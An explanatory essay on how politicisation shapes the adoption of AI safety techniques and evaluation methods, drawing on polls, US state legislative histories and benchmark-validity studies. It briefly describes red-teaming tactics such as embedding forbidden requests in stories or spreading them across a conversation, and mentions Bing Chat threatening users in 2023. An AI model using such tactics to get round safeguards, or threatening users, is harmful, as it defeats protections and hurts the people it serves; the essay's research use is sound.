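# How politicisation affects the adoption of AI safety and evaluation methods, independent of their measured effectiveness

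## The methods, the people who adopt them and what politicisation means

AI safety is the field that seeks to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Its methods include safety techniques, which change a model or how people can use it so that it does less harm, and evaluation methods, which are procedures for finding out what a model can do or tends to do. Companies and governments choose among these methods based partly on measured effectiveness (how well a method does its stated job on a stated test), and also on cost, legal duty and public pressure. A method may also come to look left-wing, right-wing or like one movement's project, and people may then adopt or drop it for that reason, whatever its test results.

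In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend this broad definition of the field. They observe that many researchers use "AI safety" only for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal or outside the field. So tests for bias and tests for dangerous abilities tend to belong to different research communities, and each community can attract its own political supporters and opponents.

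### Safety techniques and evaluation methods

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In preference training, which comes afterwards, the model writes several answers to one request, people (or another model) mark the answer they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers of that kind more likely. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that this method is attractive because a person can often judge a complicated answer more easily than write a good one. If the raters consistently prefer a refusal over a recipe for nerve gas, the trained model will usually refuse to give the recipe.

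Because a safeguard that usually works may not be enough, developers can add a blocking classifier, a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks the user's request, the main model's answer or both. It scores how likely the text is to concern a forbidden subject, such as growing a pathogen, and the system withholds the answer if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold blocks a larger share of dangerous requests but also more harmless ones, such as questions about biology homework.

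A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Testers might give it a series of tasks that involve breaking into a practice computer network, then score its performance, sometimes alongside that of human experts. In red teaming, testers pose as ill-intentioned users. They rephrase a forbidden request, put it inside a story or spread it over a long conversation to get the model to comply, then report which attacks worked and how often. The two methods can give different pictures of the same model, since one with dangerous capabilities may be very hard to trick.

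Fairness audits check whether a system treats demographic groups differently. An auditor could send a hiring program the same set of CVs twice, changing only the names to suggest different ethnic groups, and report the share of applicants invited to interview each time and the gap between the two. Political-neutrality tests make a similar comparison for opinions. A tester asks a chatbot for an essay in favour of a tax cut and then for one against it, and graders score whether the chatbot was equally willing to write both and whether the essays are equally full and well argued.

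Any of these tests can be part of a third-party audit, in which an outside organisation tests the model or checks the developer's safety claims. For example, the developer might give the auditor access some weeks before release, and the auditor would repeat the network-intrusion tasks and report whether its scores match the developer's.

### Who adopts a method

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide which techniques to build into a model, which tests to run before release, and what result would delay the release. Government agencies decide which models to examine and what evidence suppliers must provide when the agencies buy AI systems. The United States and Britain each have a government body for testing models, and both have changed their names since 2025.

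Legislatures decide what the law requires. American states have been the most active. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported that by the middle of 2026, state legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots that year and enacted 14. According to Fortune (2026), Connecticut, Washington and Utah required developers to embed data in digital content so that users can tell whether AI made or altered it.

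Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write the documents that define how to conduct a test properly. Following a standard is normally voluntary until a law or contract cites it. A statute might require a "bias audit" without specifying how many CVs the auditor must send or how large a gap counts as failure. Whoever sets those details therefore determines much of the statute's effect.

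### Political labels, politicisation and polarisation

A method is politicised when it becomes a marker of a party or ideological camp, so that people judge it partly by who supports it. A political label associates a method with a party, movement or ideology. In American arguments over AI, "woke" ties a method to the cultural left, "doomer" to people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, and "effective altruist" to effective altruism, a movement based on the idea that people should use rational methods to do the most good they can. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill in 2009. Many of its adherents work on AI safety because they think advanced AI could destroy humanity, and Trump administration officials now use the movement's name to attack such fears.

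*Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* summarises earlier research that describes people as "cognitive misers", who collect only as much information about a complex topic as they think they need to make a decision, and rely on slogans and political labels to make it. For example, a senator with no time to learn how red teaming works can still judge it by who is calling for it.

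Polarisation is the distance between the views of opposing camps. It can be small while politicisation is high, and vice versa. The clearest measurements come from news about other subjects, so they apply to AI only by analogy. Hart, Chinn and Soroka (2020), in *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*, analysed 6,985 American news stories from March to May 2020. They measured politicisation by how often a story mentioned political actors, a looser definition than the one above, and polarisation by how much the language around Republicans differed from the language around Democrats. From mid-March, newspapers mentioned politicians more often than scientists. Network television mentioned the two about equally, or scientists more, depending on the list of search words. Yet the gap in language between the parties was no smaller on television. Politicisation and polarisation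 can also rise together, as Chinn, Hart and Soroka (2020) found for three decades of newspaper coverage of climate change in *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017*.

In the autumn of 2026, American opinion on AI appears politicised among leaders but only modestly polarised among voters. President Trump opposes slowing AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed that this was important. The parties differed more on speed, with about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thinking AI was developing too fast.

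Other polls come closer to actual methods. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put support for independent safety standards for AI companies at 86%, and *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support across parties for a government-designed test of AI developers. Tim Malloy, a Quinnipiac analyst, said in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) that the topic had become political, but also that seven in ten voters, including Republicans, would favour a candidate who wants guardrails. As Malloy paraphrased the question, it described two positions and named no party. The answers therefore show support for guardrails without a party label, and people may respond differently to the same guardrails in a bill from the other party.

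Hostility between political camps can also help to create labels. *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs*, a study of responses to COVID-19, found that dislike of the other party politicised questions that had seemed neutral but had little effect on questions that were already political. If AI resembles the pandemic in this respect, a partisan quarrel would do more to politicise a new, little-known test than a long-standing controversy.

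A label can be ideological without being partisan, as the two largest campaign networks in the AI fights of the 2026 midterm elections show. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) places the Public First network, which draws heavily on money from Anthropic and its staff, in an "AI Safety" faction that wants binding rules for the leading developers. The opposing network, Leading the Future, is funded by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and holds that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. Each network had one arm for Democratic candidates and another for Republican ones, so "pro-safety" identified a candidate's camp but not the candidate's party. The grouping into factions is Gage's own, and the camp may not stay bipartisan. Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House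 seats, so the camp's allies in Congress could look more partisan than its spending did.

Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, judges AI a less partisan issue in Congress than Trump's stance would suggest, and counts the Republican senators Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn among the leaders of the push to act. Wiblin is a commentator who advocates stronger rules, and his assessment is not based on a count of votes.

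### Disagreement about values, and regulation

People can also differ over a method for reasons that have nothing to do with its supporters. Two people may accept the same figures for a blocking classifier, and one may think the lost homework help a fair price for fewer dangerous answers while the other does not. That is an honest disagreement about values. *COVID-19 Pandemic, Transparency, and “Polidemic” in the Republic of Korea* draws a similar line between rivals who justify their positions openly and keep to their beliefs, and groups that make claims contrary to their own values in order to win power. Consistency gives a rough check. A legislator who opposes compulsory testing whichever party proposes it probably has a view about government, whereas one who changes sides when the sponsor changes is responding to the sponsor. (Bad faith is no part of the definition of politicisation,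 though. Someone who sincerely trusts one side's judgement can follow a label too.)

Some of the gap between the parties on AI looks like a disagreement about government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Democratic and Republican officials held fairly similar views of AI's effects but differed more over policy. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), found much the same among 129 state legislators surveyed in late 2021 and early 2022. About 67% of the Democrats preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight, compared with 38% of the Republicans. The parties did not differ significantly on one specific method, compulsory risk assessments for certain AI products, which 45% of all the legislators favoured. Only about 2% of the legislators they approached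 took part, so the percentages are rough.

Regulation can happen without politicisation, because politicians do not always divide by party or judge a rule by its backers. Jacobson and colleagues report that Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature voted unanimously in 2019 to open to public inspection all documents on the software that assesses defendants' risk before trial. In 2021, however, Colorado passed a bill on a party-line vote that required insurers to test their own use of AI for discrimination and report the results. According to Tech Policy Press, both parties pursued chatbot regulation in 2026 but split over particular provisions, such as age verification and parental supervision.

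A party-line vote does not establish politicisation either. The Idaho bill at first required proof that the software was free of bias. Some opponents denied that there was racial bias to correct, others doubted that such validation was feasible, and the requirement was dropped. Jacobson and colleagues argue that talk of racial equity provoked partisan reactions that talk of transparency did not. But the doubt about feasibility was a doubt about effectiveness, and we cannot determine from one bill's history how much each objection mattered.

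### The stages of adoption

Adoption has four stages. Someone names a method in a policy, law or agreement; someone runs it; someone reports the results; and someone acts on them, for instance by delaying a release or withdrawing a product. The first stage is adoption on paper and the other three are adoption in practice.

Colorado's insurance law reached the third stage but not the fourth, since it required self-testing and self-reporting without enforcement. A 2021 Illinois amendment asked companies that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. It also lacked enforcement, yet a small group of Republicans voted against it. A method can also move back through the stages after a law has named it. Colorado lawmakers passed a law against AI discrimination in 2024 and later, Fortune reported, weakened it under pressure from Jared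 Polis, the state's Democratic governor. Support for fairness rules therefore does not always follow party lines.

Different people control each stage, and they face different risks. Naming a method is easy and public, so a label reaches its largest audience at that stage. Engineers run the tests largely out of public view. Publishing the results exposes a company to embarrassment or lawsuits, and acting on them can mean losing a product launch. A company could therefore delete the words "fairness audit" from its public policy and keep running the same comparison of CVs under the name of quality control. A government could announce a popular test and never fund it. Anyone who counted only policy documents would wrongly conclude that practice had retreated in the first case and advanced in the second.

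Adopting a formal measure can even slow later progress. A 2019 Illinois law required employers to tell candidates when AI would review their video interviews. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, argued that notification alone might do nothing about racial discrimination while making it easier for employers to justify using the software.

Suppose two methods do their stated jobs equally well on the same test, but only one carries a political label. Does the label affect how developers, agencies, legislatures and standards bodies choose which one to adopt?

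## What it means for adoption to depart from measured effectiveness

A political label affects adoption independently of measured effectiveness if two methods score equally well on the same test and adopters still treat them differently because of the label. The wider claim, that politicisation pulls adoption away from effectiveness, rests on four premises:

1. Methods gain political labels for reasons other than their performance.
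2. Adopters respond to the label even when performance is the same.
3. Without the label, adoption would follow performance more closely.
4. Researchers can measure performance separately from politics.

The claim that politicisation makes adoption depart from measured effectiveness can be partly true. If adopters respond to political labels but would have ignored performance anyway, a label still changes how many methods they adopt, though it does not make their choices less accurate. Nobody can check whether labels make choices less accurate unless researchers can measure performance separately from politics.

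### Objections to the premises

Labels may carry information about performance. Suppose a bias test gives inconsistent results for years, its supporters defend it regardless, and critics start to call it ideological. An agency that avoids the test because of that label is relying on a crude summary of the test's record. But labels can also come from association alone. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe something similar among researchers, where work by safety teams or famous safety researchers often counts as safety work by default, even when it closely resembles ordinary research on improving model capabilities. That label is professional rather than political, and the claim is based on their impression of the field, not a measurement.

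Adopters who seem to respond to a method's label may instead be responding to the people behind it. A procurement officer who cannot repeat a test has good reason to ask whether the organisation that ran it has been honest. If that organisation also belongs to a political camp, a cautious officer and a partisan one would make the same decision.

Even without political labels, organisations may ignore evidence because they are short of staff or set in their ways, in which case removing the politics would change little. It is also difficult to measure performance separately from politics, because "safe" and "fair" have no neutral definitions. Someone has to decide which harms count and how heavily, and people in different camps may decide differently.

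### A model of adoption

A simple equation separates the two ways in which a label could matter:

P(adopt) = a + bE + cL + dEL

P(adopt) is the probability that an adopter takes up a method. E is 1 if the method is effective on the stated test and 0 if it is weak. L is 1 if the method carries a political label and 0 if it does not. The coefficient a is the adoption rate of weak, unlabelled methods, and b is the gain from being effective. The coefficient c is the change a label makes for a weak method, and d is the further change it makes for an effective one.

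Take some invented numbers: a = 0.30, b = 0.20, c = -0.10 and d = -0.15. An effective, labelled method has a probability of 0.30 + 0.20 - 0.10 - 0.15 = 0.25. The four rates are:

| | Weak method | Effective method | Gain from being effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Labelled | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

The level effect, c, lowers adoption by 10 percentage points for weak and effective methods alike. The slope effect, d, shrinks the adoption advantage of effective methods from 20 points to 5, so the label lowers an effective method's adoption by 25 points in total.

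The level effect reduces the number of effective methods in use, while the slope effect also reduces the share of methods in use that work. In a hypothetical pool of 100 weak and 100 effective methods, adopters would take up 30 weak and 50 effective ones if there were no labels, so about 63% of the methods they used would work. The level effect alone would lower those numbers to 20 and 40, leaving fewer effective methods in use but raising the share that works to 67%. Adding the slope effect would bring the numbers to 20 and 25, and the share would fall to 56%.

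An average over all adopters can hide a label's influence. Suppose the label attracts one camp as strongly as it repels the other, so that c is +0.10 for supporters and -0.10 for opponents, while d is -0.15 for both. Supporters then adopt 40% of weak methods and 45% of effective ones, and opponents adopt 20% and 25%. If the camps are equally large, average adoption of weak methods is 30%, the same as without the label, but average adoption of effective methods falls from 50% to 35%. A researcher who measured only the adoption of weak methods, or only the average of c, would conclude that the label made no difference.

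The size of the slope effect also depends on whether adoption rates are compared by difference or by ratio. If a label halved every method's chance of adoption, the rates would fall from 30% and 50% to 15% and 25%. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 10, which looks like a slope effect, but an effective method would still be 1.67 times as likely to be adopted as a weak one. In the worked example, the ratio drops from 1.67 to 1.25, so adopters respond less to effectiveness by either measure. Studies of labels should ideally report both the difference and the ratio.

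### Confounders, and politics inside the evidence

c and d would be harder to obtain from actual adoption records, because labelled and unlabelled methods differ in other ways, such as cost. A fairness audit may require data on applicants' ethnicity that a company does not hold, while a blocking classifier may need only a software update. If only the audit carries a label, a simple comparison would attribute the effect of its higher cost to politics. A method may also gain its label in the same year that a new law requires it or a recession cuts the budget for it. A method's sponsor may bring money and engineers as well as a reputation, and adoption may fall when that help ends. Experiments that show people the same method under different labels avoid most of these problems, but they usually record opinions rather than decisions by companies or agencies.

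Politics can also influence E itself, which is a harder problem. Governments and donors decide which methods researchers test, and the owners of the results decide which to publish. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that labelled and unlabelled methods are equally good, but that 60% of the unlabelled ones have a published result showing that they work and only 20% of the labelled ones do. Suppose also that adopters care only about published results, so c and d are both zero. They adopt 0.30 + (0.20 × 0.60) = 42% of unlabelled methods and 0.30 + (0.20 × 0.20) = 34% of labelled ones. A researcher who compares methods with the same published results will find no effect of the label, even though it has lowered adoption by 8 percentage points by reducing the published evidence. Holding measured effectiveness fixed therefore isolates the direct effect of politics on adopters and misses its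 effect on the evidence. A government body that stops publishing its test reports could reduce adoption in this way even if no adopter acts on partisan grounds.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists several ways in which the evidence on AI is already biased. Companies disclose selectively: after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes. Some harms are also easier to study than others. Developers can readily train a model to stop making hostile remarks about a group, but subtler associations remain in its language. And the firms that regulation would affect do much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. These pressures are mostly commercial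 and cultural rather than partisan, but partisan pressure on funding or disclosure would distort the evidence in the same way.

### How closely adopters follow evidence when party politics is absent

The best available evidence on how large b is for an uncontested method comes from American city governments, and it bears on AI only by analogy. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services. The trials tested "nudges", small changes to letters and emails meant to get residents to do things such as pay a bill on time or apply for a job with the police. Each city sent different versions to residents at random and compared the responses.

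Conditions favoured acting on the evidence, because the changes were cheap, the cities' own staff had helped design them, and the cities had dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began. From March 2021 the researchers spent a year contacting every department involved to find out whether it had used a tested nudge after its trial ended.

Departments had adopted the nudges in 20 of 73 cases, or 27%. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 25% of the nudges with negative results, 25% of those with positive but statistically insignificant results, and 30% of those with positive and significant results. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the lowest third of trials to 38% in the highest, but a difference that large could have arisen by chance. Researchers and other forecasters had predicted a steeper rise, from 13% to 49%.

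Cities were more likely to adopt a nudge if they had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. When the trial only changed the content of an existing communication, the city kept a nudge 67% of the time (14 of 21 trials). When the city had created the communication for the trial, it kept a nudge 12% of the time (6 of 52), and in the remaining cases it usually sent nothing afterwards. The gap persisted when the researchers compared trials within the same city, and it was about the same for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, as for paper ones.

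DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. A city that already sends a yearly reminder has staff and a routine for it, so it can easily improve the wording, whereas a new letter needs someone to take charge of it every year. In a survey, city employees similarly rated priority from decision-makers as the most useful help in adopting successful nudges, and stronger evidence and simple reminders as the least useful. The researchers estimate that the cities obtained about a third of the improvement that adopting every successful nudge would have brought.

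If a significant positive result counts as effective, the model's b was only about 5 percentage points across all the trials, so a political label could hardly have made these cities much less responsive to evidence. Among existing communications, however, adoption rose from 45% without a significant result to 90% with one. Each percentage is based on only about ten trials, but they suggest that organisations can follow evidence closely once a routine is in place. The premise that, without politics, adoption would track performance is therefore more plausible for changes to existing procedures than for new procedures.

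A similar divide may exist in AI. A developer that already does red teaming before each release can replace its set of attacks with a better one fairly easily. A first third-party audit requires a contract, secure access to the model and staff to answer the auditor's questions, and the practice could lapse after one trial even without political opposition. If politically labelled methods are newer on average, researchers who ignored inertia would mistake its effects for those of politics.

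The city trials did not compare labelled and unlabelled versions of the same nudge, so they cannot show what effect a label would have had. Politics can also affect the trials. DellaVigna and colleagues cite research on policy experiments in China which found that site selection and extra effort by politicians probably biased the measured results. Politics would therefore still have influenced, to some extent, the decisions of an official who followed those results faithfully.

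### Whether safety tests measure safety

A safety technique is effective if a model causes less harm with it than without it, and an evaluation method is effective if its score reflects the property it is meant to measure, a quality researchers call construct validity. Much of the evidence on both comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

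In 2024 Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measured anything distinct from general ability. They used principal component analysis to combine several dozen language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score for each model. This score captured about 70% of the variation between the models. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

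About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The correlation with capability was 82% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure much the same thing, is also about 81%. A company could raise its "safety" scores just by building a larger model, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. But resistance to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, had a weak negative correlation with capability, and more capable models did markedly worse on tests of flattery and of knowledge useful for making weapons.

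The models in that study are now old, and a low correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is good. But newer research has found related problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. They tested whether benchmarks intended to measure the same thing rank models in a similar order. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks generally did. Safety benchmarks often did not, and the correlations for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content were frequently near or below zero. Two benchmarks were more likely to rank models similarly if they scored answers in the same way than if they were intended to measure the same concept. The main findings held for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

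BBQ is a set of questions about stereotypes. A typical item says that a man and a woman often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. Ren and colleagues had earlier found a high correlation with capability for the BBQ questions that have a definite answer but not for the ambiguous ones, so a developer's choice of which part to report could change the apparent result.

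Reporting practices add further uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without those, readers often cannot tell whether one method really outperformed another. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates, which can give a mildly rude reply the same weight as usable advice on weapons. Only 38% based their definitions on an established framework, an outside regulation or a social standard.

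These defects make political influence harder to identify, though none is political in itself. If labelled methods are worse in ways that a poor benchmark misses, adopters who avoid them for sound reasons will look prejudiced. Adopters may also have better evidence than outsiders. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said that their safety evaluations relied on red teaming, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. Five interviews cannot establish how common this is, but where it happens, a company that drops a method with good published scores may be acting on private results.

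Researchers can measure a method's performance separately from politics only when the method has a narrowly defined task. For example, they can run the same model with and without a blocking classifier, on the same set of dangerous and harmless requests, and count the errors in each case. Because the model does not change, a general improvement in capability cannot account for the difference. A single score for a model's "safety" or "bias" supports much weaker conclusions.

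### Demands for more evidence

Since the evidence is weak, adopters can always ask for more, and people disagree about whether such requests are scientific caution or a way to delay. Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is essential but argue that setting too high a standard for it is self-defeating, because without disclosure rules nobody outside the companies can gather it. They compare the AI debate with earlier ones over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industries stressed scientific uncertainty to postpone regulation.

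Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutritional labels is process regulation. They think that ignorance about risks can justify delaying a ban, but that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, since these produce information. They propose 15 process measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.

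The opposing argument is that weak methods should face a high bar. A compulsory test that does not work costs money, and it can give false assurance and protect a company from criticism. Representative Flowers feared that a duty to notify candidates would have similar effects in Illinois. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, whom Casper and colleagues criticise, asked for a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal". Casper and colleagues would allow much the same standard for bans, so the two groups are closer than their rhetoric suggests. They differ most over how much a reporting duty costs and how useful the reports would be. The validity research complicates both groups' positions on usefulness. An independent risk assessment yields useful evidence only if its tests measure the right thing, but researchers cannot easily improve the tests if companies do not have to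 share results. Desai and colleagues acknowledged that others could use their findings to argue against safety testing, but said that they wanted to strengthen it.

Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen authors in Bommasani's group had ties to for-profit companies that their article did not disclose. This is a reason to check the group's argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong. Politicisation encourages the mistake of rejecting a standard of evidence because of who proposed it.

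Inconsistency is a better sign of delay, as when legislators change sides after a bill's sponsor changes. In the model, demanding trial data on every compulsory test reduces the adoption of labelled and unlabelled methods alike, and it makes adoption more responsive to effectiveness if it screens out mostly weak methods. If legislators demand the data only for the other side's tests, the extra burden appears as a label effect. Demands for evidence come from both parties. Casper and colleagues quote Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, who called for an empirical basis when he vetoed a California bill on the risks of advanced models. They also quote Jacob Helberg, who said in connection with the Trump administration's priorities that there was no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. We cannot tell from either statement whether the speaker would apply the same standard to a method he liked.

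### When rejecting an effective method is reasonable

An adopter can accept that a method does its stated job well and still reject it because they think it is the wrong job. One benchmark that Desai and colleagues examined asks a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as education, age, race and sex. It compares how often the model predicts a high income for each group, and gives a better score for a smaller gap. A model that knows about existing inequalities in income may predict larger gaps and so score worse. Two people who agree on every score could still reasonably disagree about whether the test is a good one, and about which model is better, if one wants AI systems to avoid reproducing inequality and the other wants accurate predictions.

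Safety tests involve the same trade-off as setting a blocking classifier's threshold. In the same study, models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that sounded dangerous, and no benchmark can determine which error matters more. The biases that a test should cover also depend on where it is used. Casper and colleagues note that Western discussions of fairness often concentrate on race and gender, whereas caste, religion and language are major sources of disadvantage in India. An Indian agency could therefore reject an American bias test for omitting caste even if the test works as described.

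Even specialists can disagree about what counts as harm. Li and colleagues interviewed a developer who had trouble getting psychiatric experts to agree on which chatbot responses were harmful, despite training sessions and several rounds of rating. Some interviewees treated such disagreement as an error to reduce, while others thought it reflected real differences in what people mean by safety. Yu and colleagues lean towards the second view when demographic groups differ systematically in their ratings, and recommend that benchmark developers state whose values a score reflects.

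An adopter's objection that a test measures the wrong thing is more convincing if the adopter can say what it should measure instead and would accept a test that measured it. Adoption records rarely contain that information, so a sincere disagreement about what to measure can look the same as a reaction to the test's political label.

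## How a safety method acquires a political label

A new method rarely has a political label, because the parties have not yet taken positions on it. Jacobson and colleagues identify four "partisan triggers" that can give it one: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, which policy area they place the method in, and which stakeholders speak for and against it.

Software that ranks job applicants can become a partisan issue through the way legislators describe it, the rule they propose and the groups that get involved. Calling it a source of racial injustice revives an existing argument between the parties, which calling it a secret formula may not do. A duty to notify applicants is a mild measure, but a ban raises the old question of how much government should do. Civil rights groups and business associations bring known allies with them. A bill on police software will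 meet fixed party positions if legislators treat it as a matter of crime, but perhaps not if they treat it as a matter of how the state uses computers.

### Four triggers in state legislatures

Jacobson and colleagues sent their survey to 7,355 state legislators, and the 129 who answered came from 44 states. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part. The researchers also found five cases of states enacting AI regulation between 2019 and 2022, and studied the votes, testimony and speeches behind four of them: one in Idaho, one in Illinois and two in Colorado.

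The legislators mostly agreed on general questions. About 65% preferred to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait, with no significant gap between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed more on specific questions. Support for expanding the government's own AI expertise was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans, and 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. These gaps are rough estimates because the sample included only about 40 Democrats.

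All four triggers appear in the history of Idaho's 2019 law on software that assesses defendants before trial. Supporters of the bill told a House committee that such software let in racial bias. Mark Manweiler, who spoke for the state's criminal defence lawyers, then said the unfairness of cash bail was real while the danger from algorithms was theoretical. Chaney, the bill's Republican sponsor, then stressed a different problem, that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave each factor.

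The policy tool changed along with the problem. After the bill narrowly cleared the committee, legislators dropped the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased but kept the one for public disclosure, with no exception for trade secrets.

The stakeholders also split along unusual lines. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, helped to draft the bill and testified for it. Its members depend on defendants needing cash bail, which reformers wanted to replace using the software. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over the algorithms that Idaho used in decisions about Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. That example interested legislators who had opposed the bill, and it shifted the debate from criminal justice to the state's use of technology.

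Jacobson and colleagues call this last move "subsystem shopping", the search for the policy area with the most favourable politics. The problem and the tool also changed during the same debate, so the unanimous final vote cannot be attributed to this move alone.

Before the party-line vote on Colorado's 2021 insurance bill, fourteen witnesses from insurance and business opposed it or asked for large exemptions, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later, legislators considered a tougher bill that paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. Six academics supported it, only two witnesses opposed it, and some of the Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for it. So a strong policy tool does not always divide the parties. However, the researchers looked only at bills that became law, and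 a political label may mostly hurt the chances of bills that never reach a vote.

Jacobson and colleagues give several reasons why the early agreement narrowed. Legislators increasingly tied AI to subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions, lobbying became better coordinated, and proposals moved from notices and disclosure to stricter duties. Some of the agreement had also been shallow. Republicans could support a notification rule because it implicitly approved the use of AI in hiring, while Democrats could support it as a step towards stronger rules.

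### The Biden administration as sponsor

A method can also take its label from the politician who introduces it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, and directed agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms. His administration soon set up the AI Safety Institute to develop tests. Many Americans would therefore have first heard of both dangerous-capability tests and fairness audits as part of a Democratic president's programme.

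Republican critics objected to the order on its merits. Biden had based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. At a March 2024 House hearing called "White House Overreach on AI", and elsewhere, critics argued that he was stretching emergency powers to regulate an industry without Congress. They also warned that new burdens would slow American companies. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Economists could investigate the claim about innovation. The charge of left-wing ideas fits the provisions on discrimination better than the tests for weapons knowledge, but Republicans applied it to the whole order.

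President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The next month Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. Jacobson and colleagues cite his remark and the renaming of the AI Safety Institute later that year as evidence that federal policy had shifted.

Biden's sponsorship cannot explain all of the Republican opposition, because Republican legislators already supported formal regulation less than Democrats did in the 2021–22 survey. They were not significantly less supportive of compulsory risk assessments, which resemble what Biden later required. If Republican support for such assessments fell after October 2023 while Democratic support held, that would be evidence that the sponsor mattered, but the survey ended too early to test this.

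### Labels from researchers and industry critics

Labels also come from the left and from within AI research. Researchers in "AI ethics" mostly study harms that existing systems cause, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers, rather than future catastrophes. Their dispute with "AI safety" researchers became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known critique of language models, replied that the letter reflected longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a leading priority, and that it ignored current harms.

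Some of the dispute over safety methods is honest disagreement about priorities, since a regulator with money for one test has to choose which harm to look for. The dispute becomes about labels when someone dismisses a test for weapons knowledge as longtermist, or a fairness audit as woke, without asking whether the test works.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of technology companies, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established safety engineering with vaguer terms and weaker thresholds, especially for military uses. In older fields, regulators set a tolerable level of risk and require evidence that a system stays within it. Aviation regulators, for example, expect failures that would destroy a large passenger aircraft to occur less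 than about once in a billion flight hours. A red-teaming report that lists the attacks that worked over a few weeks of testing contains no comparable figure.

Developers could reply that a general-purpose chatbot has no single use on which to base a failure rate, and that older methods were mostly designed for accidents rather than for users who want to cause harm. That reply is weaker once a military buyer has chosen a particular use. The dispute is about what the methods can establish, and people can settle much of it without considering who belongs to which camp.

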